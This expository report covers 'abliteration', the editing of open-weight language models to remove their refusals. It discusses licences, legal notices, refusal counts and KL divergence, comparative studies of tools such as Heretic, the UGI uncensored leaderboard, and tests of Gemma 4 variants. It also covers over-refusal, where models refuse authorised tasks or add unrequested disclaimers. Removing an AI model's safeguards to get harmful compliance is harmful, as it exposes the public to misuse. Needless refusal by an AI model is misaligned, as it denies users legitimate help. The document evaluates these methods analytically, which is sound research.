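The original model's licence normally still applies after someone edits the weights, but licence terms vary widely. Apache 2.0, which covers many Qwen models, lets anyone use, change and sell the material. Anyone who publishes a modified version must include the licence, keep the existing notices and state that they changed the files. The MIT licence mainly requires publishers to keep the copyright notice and the licence text. Neither licence restricts what people may use a model for, so removing its refusals doesn't breach them.

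huihui-ai labels its Qwen3.5 variant as Apache 2.0 and links to Alibaba's licence file. Its warning against commercial use is therefore only a recommendation, since the licence allows such use. Hugging Face's own content rules apply in either case.

Even these simple licence terms can be wrong on copied model cards. CodeDoes lists the GLM-5 variant under Apache 2.0, while Zen LM lists the same weights under MIT. Unless Z.ai offered both licences, at least one label is wrong. The two licences differ little in practice, but the conflict shows that a copied card is poor evidence of a user's legal position.

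Meta's terms for Llama are stricter. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* requires anyone who distributes a model built using Llama 3.2 to start its name with "Llama" and include a specific copyright notice. huihui-ai's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-abliterated* follows the naming rule, and Featherless AI's *huihui-ai/Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-abliterated* (2024) lists it under the Llama 3.3 licence. Newer huihui-ai releases put "Huihui" first, which is fine for a Qwen model but would break the rule for one based on Llama.

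Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* also comes with a use policy, which bans uses such as generating spam and impersonating people, and requires those who build on the model to tell users about its known dangers. huihui-ai's standard warnings might partly meet that last requirement, but they can't make a prohibited use acceptable, and a publisher can't transfer its own duties to users with a disclaimer. According to ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement*, a third-party analysis of the Llama 3 terms, Meta can end the licence after any breach and demand that the user delete the model, though courts in some countries may not enforce this.

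Meta has acted against abliterated models at least once. In May 2026, the Heretic project removed its Llama variants from every repository it controlled after a company representing Meta sent it a legal notice, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* gives the same account. Both rely on the project's public statement, and neither identifies the licence term that Meta invoked. The project complied without a court ruling, so the case doesn't establish that abliteration breaches Meta's use policy.

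The notice also reached only one publisher's repositories. Meta had achieved much wider removal on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in March 2023. In its *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), Meta alleged that all or most copies of a repository infringed its copyright as much as the original did, and GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. GitHub could do this because it recorded which repositories were copies. Reposts like kepom's and rbinrs's, whose cards don't mention skyblanket, would be harder to find this way.

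## A comparison of abliteration tools and the two numbers publishers report

Many cards for abliterated models report a refusal count and a KL divergence. The refusal count is the number of harmful requests, often out of 100, that the variant declined. The KL divergence measures how much the variant's next-word probabilities differ from the original model's on harmless requests. Low values for both suggest that the edit removed refusals and changed little else. Heretic, Weidmann's abliteration program, automatically searches for an edit that makes both numbers small.

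Some users now ask for these figures. In *prove it pls* on Hugging Face, kalle07 asked a publisher for the KL divergence of a new variant. The publisher gave 0.1789, and kalle07 called that figure, together with 9 refusals, "more or less okay". kalle07 also pointed to a grading scheme on another publisher's page. It gives the top grade to variants with fewer than 10 refusals in 100 and a KL divergence below 0.10, and the bottom grade to those with more than 25 refusals and a KL divergence above 0.21.

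amarck reports refusal keywords in 66 of 100 responses and a KL divergence of 0.0088 on the model card for *Qwen3.8-27B-Heretic*, an edited Qwen model. The edit changed the model very little, and the model apparently still refuses most harmful requests. A low KL divergence is easy to achieve without reducing refusals, since an unedited model scores zero.

### What KL divergence measures

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each one, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. KL divergence compares two such sets of probabilities. If P(i) is the probability that the original model gives to token i, and Q(i) is the probability that the variant gives to it, the formula is:

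D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × ln[P(i) / Q(i)]

Σ adds up the results for all tokens, and ln is the natural logarithm, so the answer is in units called nats.

Suppose someone asks for a breakfast idea and the model can begin its answer with only three words. The original gives "porridge" a probability of 0.7, "eggs" 0.2 and "toast" 0.1. The variant gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The calculation has one term for each word:

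- porridge: 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) ≈ 0.108
- eggs: 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) ≈ −0.081
- toast: 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) = 0

The total is about 0.027 nats. The term for "eggs" is negative because the variant gives that word a higher probability than the original does, but the total cannot be negative. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it has no upper limit. It also depends on the order of comparison, so measuring from the variant to the original gives about 0.029.

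Heretic's figure is an average over 100 harmless requests, and it covers only the first token of each response.

### Why a low value doesn't prove that reasoning is intact

The solution to a mathematics problem can run to hundreds of tokens, and the first is often "To" or "First". A variant could begin exactly as the original would and still make an arithmetic error six lines later. Small chances of error also add up. If an edit added a 1% chance of ruining the answer at each of 20 steps, about 18% of previously correct solutions would be wrong.

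A variant can have a very small KL divergence from the original and still give a different answer. Suppose that, at some step, the original assigns a probability of 0.51 to "add" and 0.49 to "subtract", and the variant reverses them. The KL divergence at that step is only about 0.0008 nats, but a program that always picks the most likely token will now choose "subtract" instead of "add".

Averaging also hides uneven damage. An average of 0.027 over 100 requests could mean a small shift on every request, or a shift of 2.7 on one and none on the other 99. If most of the requests are everyday ones, the average may barely reflect a loss of ability in mathematics or programming.

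Researchers also disagree about what counts as low. Richard Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, describes values below 0.1 as excellent preservation and values above 1.0 as a sign of significant change. *Willing but Unable* (2026), a study of models that write code, reports values from 1.39 to 1.57 and treats them as consistent with preserved ability. The two studies used different tools and prompts, so their figures may not be comparable. The code study also checked whether the variants' programs were valid, compiled and kept the structure of the original files. It claims only "structural preservation" because a program can pass those checks and still do the wrong thing.

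### The margin of error in a refusal count

A refusal count estimates a variant's true refusal rate from a sample of requests. If a variant would refuse a share p of all requests of a certain kind, the chance that it refuses none of 100 independent ones is (1 − p)^100. That chance is about 5% when p is 3%, so a count of 0 in 100 is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. For other large samples with no refusals, the upper bound is about 3 divided by the number of requests.

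Counts above zero have wider margins. Young's 95% intervals for the true refusal rate are 0.6% to 7.0% for 2 refusals in 100, 10.1% to 24.4% for 16, and 16.7% to 33.2% for 24. The last two ranges overlap widely, so a difference of eight refusals between two variants may be due to chance. The grading scheme's cutoff at 10 refusals is much finer than 100 requests can support.

These calculations assume that the requests are independent. If half of them were rewordings of the other half, the test would contain about 50 separate requests, and zero refusals would be compatible with a refusal rate of nearly 6%. The result also applies only to requests like those in the set. A variant that answers 100 questions about fraud may still refuse questions about weapons.

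The same model can also refuse a request once and answer it the next time. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), a study of translation and summarising tasks from the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, found that refusal was partly random and recommended asking more than once. It also found that models that never refused could add disclaimers to more than a quarter of their outputs. A keyword check can mistake such disclaimers for refusals. This is largely why Young's keyword check labelled 27.8% of 900 responses as refusals, while a separate classifier labelled only 4.3%.

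### Young's comparison of four tools

In December 2025, Young, a researcher at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, published his comparison of Heretic, DECCP, ErisForge and FailSpy's original software library. It used 16 chat models with roughly 7 to 15 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. Heretic ran on all 16, DECCP on 11, ErisForge on 9 and FailSpy's library on 5. Young didn't try every tool on every model, so these totals aren't success rates.

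The detailed measurements cover fewer models. Young reports refusal counts and KL divergence for Heretic alone, on eight models. He then used three standard benchmarks to test three models before and after editing with Heretic, DECCP and ErisForge. MMLU has questions from 57 academic subjects, GSM8K has grade-school math problems, and HellaSwag tests common sense about everyday situations.

Mathematics scores changed most. The table shows each original model's GSM8K score, the change in percentage points after each edit, and the KL divergence for Heretic's variant.

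| Model | KL divergence (Heretic) | Original score | Heretic | DECCP | ErisForge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.043 | 44.58% | −4.47 | −0.99 | −0.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.317 | 48.52% | −0.15 | −0.91 | −0.23 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.248 | 70.89% | −18.81 | +1.51 | −0.38 |

KL divergence was a poor guide to these losses. Heretic's DeepSeek variant had the lowest KL divergence of the eight models, 0.043, but lost more than 4 points in mathematics. The Mistral variant's was seven times as high, and it lost almost nothing. The Yi variant had a lower KL divergence than the Mistral variant but lost more than a quarter of its original score.

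Yi's loss is far too large to be sampling error, since each score has a margin of about 2.5 points either way. The gain of 1.51 points with DECCP is within that margin, so it isn't evidence that the edit improved the model. On the other two benchmarks, Heretic's average losses were below 1 point. Young attributes the difference to the chain of steps in a mathematical solution, where a small disturbance can spread through the rest of the answer.

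Heretic's average loss in mathematics was 7.81 points, compared with 0.13 for DECCP and 0.28 for ErisForge. Most of Heretic's loss came from one model, Yi, without which its average would be 2.31 points. The size of Heretic's average loss therefore depended largely on which three models were chosen.

These averages also don't show which tool works best, because the paper contains no refusal counts for DECCP or ErisForge. An edit that hardly changes a model will preserve nearly all of its abilities but may also leave its refusals in place. ErisForge changed the MMLU scores of DeepSeek and Yi by 0.03 points or less, which could mean that the edit was very precise or very weak. A fair comparison would first bring each tool's variants to a similar refusal rate and then measure their losses in ability, as Young recommends for future work.

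### How far the results depended on the model

Across the eight models, Heretic's variants had between 2 and 54 refusals in 100 and KL divergences between 0.043 and 1.646. Young found that the variants that had changed most also tended to refuse most, with a correlation of 0.87, although one might expect larger changes to leave fewer refusals. Some models seem to be harder to edit, so the edit changes them heavily and still leaves many refusals.

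Two models, Qwen2.5-7B and StableLM-2-12B, account for most of this correlation. Both had KL divergences above 1.6 and more than 40 refusals. Among the other six models, the correlation is only about 0.31. Heretic therefore worked badly on two models, but these results are weak evidence of a general correlation.

The model with 2 refusals was Zephyr-7B-beta. Young suggests that it was easy to edit because its developers used a single method of preference training, whereas most of the others had several stages. But Zephyr's developers trained it without explicit attention to safety, and it may have refused few requests to begin with. Young doesn't report how often the eight original models refused, so readers can't tell how much Heretic reduced Zephyr's refusals.

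This omission matters because original models have very different refusal rates. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), a follow-up paper, reports that a judge model labelled 55.7% of one Mistral model's responses to harmful requests as refusals, compared with 88.3% for a Gemma model. A variant with a 40% refusal rate would be about 16 percentage points below the Mistral model or 48 below the Gemma model.

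The follow-up compared older and newer releases from the same model families, because Weidmann had reported that conventional abliteration worked poorly on the latest models. Young made 42 main variants from ten originals and tested them on 972 harmful requests that he had not used for tuning. He found that newer models were not generally more resistant to abliteration. With one group of editing methods, a new Olmo model kept 36.9 points more refusals than its predecessor, while a new Mistral model kept 1.2 points fewer.

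The results also depended on the source of the requests. With the same group of methods, the newer Gemma model's refusal rate was 49.3 points higher than the older one's on requests for malicious code, but 6.8 points lower on four public sets of harmful requests. Young compiled the malicious-code set himself, and it made up about a fifth of the test. A refusal rate for the whole test hides this reversal.

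The same tool can give different results when it is run again on the same model. When Young repeated the automated search on two small models, the refusal rates of the ten resulting variants changed by a median of 9.4 points, and one changed by 25.2. Sampling error with 972 requests is only about 3 points either way. His main results for larger models come from one run each, so he treats many of the differences between releases as provisional. For the same reason, the single runs in his 2025 comparison are better evidence of how much results can vary than of any tool's typical performance.

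The newer study confirmed the weakness of KL divergence, finding almost no correlation (−0.03) between first-token KL divergence and the average change in benchmark scores across 56 edited models. One Gemma 4 variant lost an average of 21.4 points across five benchmarks, and 53.0 points on one of them, a programming test, although the search had kept its KL divergence within 0.1. In 2025, Young had called values below 0.1 excellent.

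A measure that covered whole responses tracked changes in benchmark scores more closely. Young took the original model's answers to harmless requests and calculated how much less probability each variant assigned to them, token by token. The correlation with the change in benchmark scores was −0.48, so variants that departed further from the original tended to lose more ability. That correlation is too weak for the measure to replace a direct test of mathematics or programming.

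### What a fall in refusals can show

A better set of measurements needs rules for interpreting them. David and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, propose some for security research, where a model may fail a legitimate task either because it refuses or because it lacks the skill. Their protocol measures five things separately:

- how often the model refuses authorised security tasks
- how often it makes a real attempt at them
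- how well it performs them
- how well it performs ordinary tasks
- how often it complies with harmful requests outside the authorised work

An abliterated model can attempt more tasks without completing more. Suppose that an imaginary model, Heron, gets 100 authorised tasks, refuses 30, fails 30 and completes 40, and that its abliterated variant refuses none. If the variant also completes 40, it attempts 30 more tasks but completes no more than Heron did. If it completes 60, Heron was refusing some tasks it had the ability to complete.

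David and Gervais set out six patterns and the conclusion that each would support:

| Finding | Interpretation | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer refusals, unchanged task success | Surface removal only | Refusals fell |
| Fewer refusals, higher task success, stable general ability | Useful removal | The model became more useful for authorised tasks |
| Fewer refusals, lower general ability | Damaging removal | Refusal and competence may be linked |
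| Fewer refusals, more unsafe compliance outside the authorised work | Unsafe removal | The scope for misuse grew |
| Editing the model and rewording the prompt have different effects | The place of the change matters | Changing a model differs from changing its input |
| A random edit has the same effect | Non-specific damage | The claimed cause lacks support |

The random edit is a control, similar to a placebo in a drug trial. Suppose Heron refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and its variant refuses 5, and the contributor attributes the fall to removing a specific refusal pattern. If a random edit of similar size leaves 88 refusals, that explanation becomes more credible. If the random edit leaves only 7, the explanation loses its support, because any large enough edit might have produced the same fall, perhaps by making the model incoherent.

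Under these rules, a model card that gives only a refusal count and a KL divergence can show at most that refusals fell, and only if it includes the original model's refusal count. KL divergence can't replace a test of general ability, as the Gemma 4 variant's programming score shows.

Young's result for Yi suggests that removing refusals with Heretic damaged the model's mathematics, but DECCP and ErisForge left its mathematics score almost unchanged. The damage may therefore have come from Heretic's particular edit rather than from any link between refusal and mathematics. Refusal counts for the DECCP and ErisForge variants would help to settle this.

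The rules have limits. A variant can fit several patterns at once, for example by becoming both better at authorised work and easier to misuse. David and Gervais set no numerical thresholds for "unchanged" or "stable", so someone using a small test could miss a real loss and report stability. Most general-purpose abliterated models fit the category of unsafe removal almost by definition, because their publishers want them to answer the harmful requests in the test.

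### When a tool is tuned to its own test

Heretic tries many versions of an edit and scores each one by its refusal count and KL divergence. If a publisher puts the winning version's scores on the model card, they will usually overstate how well the model does on other requests, because a version can win partly by happening to do well on the requests used to score it.

If 50 candidate edits all have a true refusal rate of 10%, their refusal counts on a test of 100 requests will still vary by chance. If they vary independently, the lowest count will typically be about 4. A publisher who selects that version and reports 4 refusals has reported the test honestly, but 100 new requests would probably produce about 10.

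Tuning can also exploit how the test scores responses. If the program counts certain phrases as refusals, an edit can score better by making those phrases rarer, even if the answers become no more useful. Similarly, a first-token KL divergence stays low when an edit preserves the opening of a response but damages the rest.

Young's follow-up shows how large the gap can be. Variants with fewer refusals on the tuning requests generally also had fewer on the held-out ones. But when he compared editing methods on each model, the best method in tuning also ranked first on the held-out requests in only 7 of 12 comparisons. His 2025 refusal counts probably have the same bias, because they came from the public collection of harmful requests on which he later tuned Heretic, and the paper mentions no separate test set.

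A published count can be hard to reproduce for other reasons too. The account heretic-org reported 0 refusals in 100 for a variant of Qwen3.8-27B. Young ran the same method on the same original model with the same default settings and got 59 refusals in one run and 63 in another. He didn't establish why. His runs show that other people can't rely on getting the published result, but they don't prove that heretic-org's count for its own file is wrong.

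Abliteration can also remove more refusals than Young's variants suggest. He tested eight publicly available abliterated models, and four of them refused less often than the best variant he had made from the same original model. Their average benchmark scores stayed within 1 point of the original's. His results therefore reflect one limited search, and a more determined effort may succeed on models that kept refusing after his.

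amarck's card avoids part of the problem by calling its figures the "selected optimization result" and its refusals "keyword matches". It also states that the search completed 138 trials. A reader can tell from this that the count comes from the tuning process, although the card offers no independent result to compare it with.

The simplest remedy is to use separate requests for tuning and for the final test. The Swiss court study tuned Heretic on 50 requests that a Llama model had refused and that were not in the study's own benchmark. Using separate requests removes the advantage a model gets from being selected on the test itself, but it doesn't correct a faulty judge or a narrow choice of topics.

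For a fuller audit of whether an original model resists abliteration, Young recommends at least two kinds of edit and at least two runs of each. The audit would use held-out requests from more than one source, at least two automatic judges, a measure of change over whole responses, and tests of ability. People would then check a sample of the responses on which the judges disagree, and a smaller sample on which they agree, because two judges can make the same mistake. He estimates that checking 100 disagreements would be enough to measure an error rate near 10% to within about 6 percentage points. Young's study had no such human check, so all its refusal rates depend on automatic judges that no one has validated on edited models.

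## The UGI Leaderboard and its private test questions

The Uncensored General Intelligence (UGI) Leaderboard ranks language models by how much information about sensitive subjects they can and will give the user. It covers uncensored variants, original open-weight models and closed models. A Hugging Face user called DontPlanToEnd has offered it since at least 2024 and keeps the test questions secret, so publishers can't easily tune their variants to them. The leaderboard's page had 518 likes in late 2024 and about 1,800 in June 2026.

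### What the scores measure

The main UGI score rewards accurate answers on subjects that models commonly refuse to discuss. Refusals and wrong answers both lower it. The *UGI Index*, another user's ranking based on the same data, lists the leaderboard's separate scores for "natural intelligence" (NatInt), writing quality and willingness. The maintainer designed the willingness score, which is out of ten (W/10), to measure how far a model can be pushed before it refuses, disobeys its instructions or adds an ethical disclaimer.

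In the leaderboard's first version, the UGI score was the average of five groups of questions:

- activities that people generally frown upon
- information about the internet, from professional to deviant
- statistics on uncomfortable topics
- offensive stories and jokes
- political and social controversies

The whole test had roughly 65 questions and tasks. W/10 and an intelligence score called I/10 each used a small selection of them. Hampetiudo asked for a combined figure in *Add a tab for the average score between UGI, W/10 and I/10*, and the maintainer explained that W/10 and I/10 don't average out to UGI because each covers only the questions best suited to it.

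According to the file history of DontPlanToEnd's *UGI-Leaderboard*, the maintainer set aside the first version's results around January 2025. The maintainer had planned new questions for the replacement, so the five groups and their equal weights may no longer apply. The leaderboard was still being updated at the end of May 2026, but those updates may only have added results without changing the scoring.

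### A knowledgeable model and a willing one

Because the UGI score combines knowledge and willingness to answer, two very different models can get the same score. Suppose two invented models, Curlew and Plover, take a test of 100 short-answer questions. Curlew can answer most of them correctly but refuses half, whether or not it could answer them. Plover can answer far fewer correctly but refuses none.

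| | Curlew | Plover |
|---|---|---|
| Answers it knows | 80 | 40 |
| Questions it refuses | 50 | 0 |
| Correct answers it gives | 40 | 40 |

Both models score 40. If a contributor removed Curlew's refusals without damaging its knowledge, Curlew's score would double. The same edit would not improve Plover's score, because Plover has no refusals to remove.

The willingness score distinguishes the two, but it doesn't show what Curlew would have said if it had answered. That requires a measure of knowledge that refusals don't affect, which the first version of the leaderboard lacked. In *Intelligent vs Uncensored*, Animus777 asked whether a model ranked near the top "because it's more smart than the others" or because it was more uncensored. The maintainer replied that nearly all the questions were about sensitive subjects, so it was hard to rank intelligence without censorship affecting the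 result.

The maintainer's workaround, I/10, averaged scores on the questions where performance rose most closely with a model's number of parameters. The maintainer called it "kinda janky" but said that it produced a much larger gap between small and large models. That gap was inevitable because the maintainer had picked questions on which larger models tended to score higher. Another user later objected that I/10 measured size rather than intelligence, and that some large models are relatively poor and some small ones relatively good.

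The maintainer agreed to test intelligence with a separate set of questions that a model would have no reason to refuse. NatInt appears to be the result. In April 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest* listed GPT-5.5 as NatInt's new leader with 79.27, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 76.44 (Doroshenko, 2026). Neither is an uncensored variant, so a model evidently doesn't need its refusals removed to do well on NatInt.

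Recombining the separate scores can again confuse willingness with knowledge. The *UGI Index* adds three times the UGI score, twice the NatInt score and the writing score, then multiplies the total by willingness. If Curlew and Plover were equal in intelligence and writing, Plover's total would be twice Curlew's. Refusals had already halved Curlew's UGI score, so the formula penalises them a second time. The penalty is deliberate, since the index's creator describes it as a personal "rule of thumb" and wants obedient models at the top, but it doesn't make the total a better measure of knowledge.

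### From request to published row

Anyone can request a test of a model by opening a discussion on the leaderboard's page or writing to the maintainer. Some requests are very short, such as LostSpirit's *Eval request*, which consisted of a link and the word "Thanks". In *Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct-Abliterated Evaluation Request*, zetasepic introduced an abliterated model and asked for help evaluating it. The maintainer closed both discussions without a written reply. Contributors have to check the public table for their results.

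async0x42, in *Added to the UGI leaderboard*, recorded what happened after one request. This user had asked the maintainer to test a model that someone else had made, and then took the result to its creator. The new model had a slightly higher UGI score than its predecessor and the same score for predicting a person's ratings of anime series, a task in the first version. Its writing score was lower.

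The creator, who hadn't looked at the leaderboard before, thought the extra knowledge made sense because the new model was based on Qwen2.5. So the improvement may have come from Alibaba's original model rather than the creator's changes.

The lower writing score is harder to interpret. At the time, the maintainer rated a short story from each model by hand, and async0x42 wondered whether the maintainer's taste had changed since testing the first model.

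Waiting times for requests varied. maldv made a request in *maldv/Qwentile2.5-32B-Instruct* on 10 January 2025, and the maintainer closed it three days later. Disya made a request in *Eval requests* on 12 August that year, and it was apparently still open in late September. By then the leaderboard had 375 discussions, up from 79 in late 2024.

### Changes to the test

The maintainer set out a major revision in *Next Leaderboard Update Plans. Open to suggestions*, apparently in late 2024. Until then, the maintainer had entered the questions into each model by hand. An automated system would be faster and leave time for more questions, but models would need to answer in a set format so that a program could recognise the answers.

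The plan also dropped multiple-choice questions, because a model can guess the right answer. One user thought lucky guesses were a minor problem and proposed keeping the format, with refusal as one of the options. This version would measure a model's willingness by how often it chose any other option, and its knowledge by the share of those answers that were correct.

This would separate Curlew from Plover, though luck would affect the scores more than the user acknowledged. If each question had four possible answers and the models guessed whenever they didn't know, Plover would guess 60 times and get about 15 right, while Curlew would guess only 10 times and get two or three right. Plover would score about 55 overall and Curlew about 42, instead of 40 each, because a model that refuses a question gives up its chance of a lucky guess. The maintainer accepted that multiple choice could be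 useful for measuring willingness, which only requires detecting whether the model answers. However, a model that chooses a letter might still refuse to write the answer out.

System prompts caused a longer debate. A system prompt is a standing instruction that a model receives before the user's first question. In the first version, the maintainer used one that told models to answer even if a question was immoral or illegal, to test whether users could make a model uncensored if they wanted to. The prompt usually reduced refusals, but a few models, including Claude 3 Opus, objected to the instruction and refused more.

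Running every question with and without the system prompt would have halved the number of questions. The maintainer instead leaned towards calculating the UGI score without the prompt and giving two willingness scores, one for each condition, so that the test was "evaluating the model, not the system prompt". Comparing the two willingness scores helps in judging an abliterated variant, because one that complies only with the prompt has kept more of its refusal behaviour than the label "abliterated" implies.

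The maintainer also reconsidered how compressed the tested copies should be. The first version used copies compressed to about 4 bits per weight, since most people run compressed models. In *Love the UGI Leaderboard. We should add a quantized category*, Joseph717171 first suggested listing each compression level separately, but then welcomed a single standard. In the later discussion, the maintainer favoured 8 bits, to show models at their best, and then 6 bits as a compromise. A user had supplied results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that scored 65.23 on MMLU at 8 bits, 65.06 at 6 bits and 64.64 at 4 bits. Compression therefore seems to remove little knowledge, but MMLU doesn't measure refusals. The maintainer had seen little effect on willingness, while CyberNeurova found more refusals in its smaller copy.

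At least part of the plan went ahead. The later leaderboard has a separate intelligence score, and one of its files covers political ideologies, which fits a proposal to have models take a political quiz.

### How precise the scores are

In the discussion of the plans, one user noticed that the willingness scores were all rounded multiples of 10/11 and inferred that they came from only 11 questions. The user argued that with so few questions, chance could explain the difference between a 10 and a 9.1 or an 8.2, although a 7.3 is probably worse than a 10.

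Even that last comparison is doubtful. A score of 7.3 means 3 failures in 11, compared with none for the model that scored 10. If two equally willing models had 3 failures between them, one model would have all 3 about a quarter of the time. The user also recommended a margin of error and estimated that a reliable first decimal would take about 400 questions. With that many, the margin would be about half a point either way on a ten-point scale.

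The request for a margin of error puzzled the maintainer. Every model got the same questions, and with the settings used, a model usually gave the same answers each time, so there seemed to be no variation to measure. The user replied by asking whether a model that scored 9.1 would score 10 if the maintainer had written different questions on the same topics.

A UGI score needs a margin of error unless it is read only as a record of how a model handled these particular questions. Most readers want to know how the model will behave with other people's questions, and the score can only estimate that. Giving every model the same questions makes comparisons fairer, but a different set could still change the ranking.

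Much larger tests have this problem too. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) analysed the rankings of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test with 500 tasks, and could not separate the top 13 with confidence. It also found that leaders' scores tend to be too high, much like the scores of the edits that Heretic selects. A post in the Hugging Face forum thread *Top 5 models i can run with my hardware?* recommends using the UGI Leaderboard only to draw up a shortlist, which is about as much as a small difference in rank can support.

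### Private questions and public ones

The maintainer keeps the questions private so that people can't train models on them. A contributor who knew the questions could train an abliterated model to answer only those and still refuse others. Public tests lose their value over time. Hugging Face used well-known public tests to evaluate more than 11,000 models on its Open LLM Leaderboard, now archived. In 2024 it replaced those tests with ones that were more difficult and "harder to game", according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*.

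Even when the questions are private, a contributor can tune a model to the leaderboard by submitting several versions and learning from each published score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of the Chatbot Arena ranking that drew on 2 million comparisons between models, warns that participants can optimise for a leaderboard's measure instead of real usefulness. This can happen without leaked questions, since Chatbot Arena relies on users' votes and has no fixed list of questions. Testing a closed model also takes the UGI questions out of the maintainer's control, because they have to pass through the developer's servers.

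Private questions are a more serious problem when someone doubts a result. One user complained that Tiger Gemma v2 had a willingness score of 8.5 while UnslopNemo v2 had 10, although Tiger Gemma v2 was the more willing model in the user's own tests. The maintainer said this was "hard to diagnose" and suggested the small number of questions, the system prompt or the model's settings as possible causes. Nobody else could read the questions or the two models' responses to check. Outsiders couldn't be sure how many questions there were, either. If 8.5 was an exact figure, it doesn't fit the theory that there were 11 equally weighted questions, which could produce a score of 8.2 or 9.1 but nothing in between.

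A contributor to the Open LLM Leaderboard had more success with a similar complaint. In *Model benchmarks degraded after re-evaluation*, a staff member traced the disputed score to the use of a chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking in a conversation, and explained that only the latest evaluation counted. The contributor could then repeat the test with and without the template. Outsiders can also repeat tests that use HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests that *Gemma 4 12B Unified* uses to compare abliterated models.

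The maintainer could let others judge the scoring without exposing the current test by publishing a few retired questions, with the models' answers and the marks they received. An independent person could also mark a sample of responses in confidence. Both steps could reveal scoring errors that the maintainer had missed, though neither would prove that the remaining questions were good.

### One maintainer and a selection of models

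A copy of the leaderboard's files shows 675 changes and one contributor. DontPlanToEnd writes the questions, runs the tests and decides how to score them. This keeps the method consistent but makes the ranking depend on one person's judgement. That was most obvious in the first version's writing score, which used a statistical model trained on the maintainer's ratings of stories. The maintainer later promised to stop scoring stories by hand and admitted they didn't know an unbiased way to measure how appealing a style is.

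The arrangement is also fragile because it depends on the maintainer. When zhiminy reported an outage in *The leaderboard is broken down*, the maintainer fixed it but had "no clue" why it kept happening. The results file is public, so other people could preserve the existing scores if the maintainer gave up, but they would need the private questions to add comparable scores for new models.

One person also can't test thousands of variants. The maintainer told BigHuggyD, in *Is it just me*, that they didn't have time to test hundreds of models but welcomed individual recommendations. A model is therefore more likely to be in the table if its publisher or a fan knows about the leaderboard and asks for it to be tested. Publishers can hold back a variant they expect to do badly, and bulk converters have little reason to submit anything. Because the abliterated models in the table are ones that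 people thought worth recommending, they are probably better on average than the typical abliterated model on Hugging Face.

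## Abliterlitics and the side-by-side test of twelve Gemma 4 variants

In August 2026, a Hugging Face user called DreamFast ran the same tests on twelve community variants of Gemma 4 12B, a Google model with about 12 billion parameters that can reason at length before it answers. DreamFast, who also wrote the analysis that accused HauhauCS of copying Heretic, used Abliterlitics, an open-source toolkit for examining abliterated models. DreamFast's write-up, *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, relies on public tests, unlike the UGI Leaderboard, which keeps its questions private. It also links to the models' responses, so readers can check individual verdicts.

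Ten of the variants are abliterations. The other two are adapters, small files that change a model's behaviour when loaded alongside it. A contributor called Ilya626 made both by further training, with help from a model edited with Heretic.

The variants complied with between 23.8% and 89.8% of harmful requests, compared with 21.0% for Google's original. Their KL divergence, which measures the shift in next-word probabilities on harmless requests, ranged from 0.0485 to 2.279. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, one variant matched the original and another lost 22.4 points. The variant that complied least is an adapter that Ilya626 designed to change the response to one kind of request and leave other refusals in place.

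### What the four tests measure

A model stores its weights in blocks called tensors, and Gemma 4 12B has 666 of them. DreamFast compared every tensor in each variant with the original to see how many had changed and by how much. The comparison can also show whether two publishers have released the same edit, but the ten abliterations were independent of one another.

The KL divergence test covers the first token of the responses to 100 harmless requests, as Heretic's does. *Gemma 4 12B Unified* gives the median as well as the average. huihui-ai's variant has an average of 0.843 but a median of only 0.084, so a minority of the requests account for most of the divergence.

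The 13 capability tasks cover mathematics, academic knowledge, common sense, following instructions and other skills. In the multiple-choice tasks, the testing program compares the probabilities of the possible answers without letting the model reason first. This puts the scores about 25 points below Google's published ones, so only the differences between variants are informative. All twelve variants, even those that did well on everything else, lost between 1.6 and 17.2 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers a true statement to a popular misconception.

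The compliance test uses the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench. A hundred are for copyrighted text such as song lyrics, and the rest concern weapons, cybercrime, harassment, misinformation and other illegal or harmful conduct. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 judged each response in full, including the reasoning, and recorded compliance only if the response contained the requested content. A vague overview of the topic counted as a refusal, as did a response that repeated itself without producing anything. A model with a compliance rate of 89.8% may therefore have tried and failed to fulfil some of the other 10.2% of requests, rather than declining them all.

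### The size of the edit and the name on the label

The number of tensors a contributor changed is a poor predictor of the result. The table lists six of the abliterations in order of edit size.

| Publisher of the variant | Tensors changed (of 666) | KL divergence | Compliance | Change in MMLU-Pro (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| huihui-ai | 12 | 0.843 | 89.8% | −5.6 |
| llmfan46 | 16 | 0.182 | 76.3% | −6.2 |
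| heterodoxin | 60 | 0.193 | 45.8% | −0.2 |
| coder3101 | 86 | 0.282 | 81.0% | −1.3 |
| jwest33 | 329 | 0.242 | 78.0% | −4.9 |
| OpenYourMind | 620 | 2.279 | 67.0% | −22.4 |

huihui-ai made the smallest edit and got the highest compliance rate of the twelve variants, while OpenYourMind changed nearly the whole model for a lower compliance rate and much greater damage. But small edits weren't always safer. llmfan46 changed 16 tensors and lost more on MMLU-Pro than coder3101 did by changing 86. Across all ten abliterations, the rank correlation between tensors changed and compliance is −0.31, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in so small a group.

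DreamFast concludes that the location of an edit matters more than its size. That is plausible, but the test can't establish it because the contributors used different methods and edited different parts of the model. Isolating the effect of location would require applying one method to different parts while holding everything else constant.

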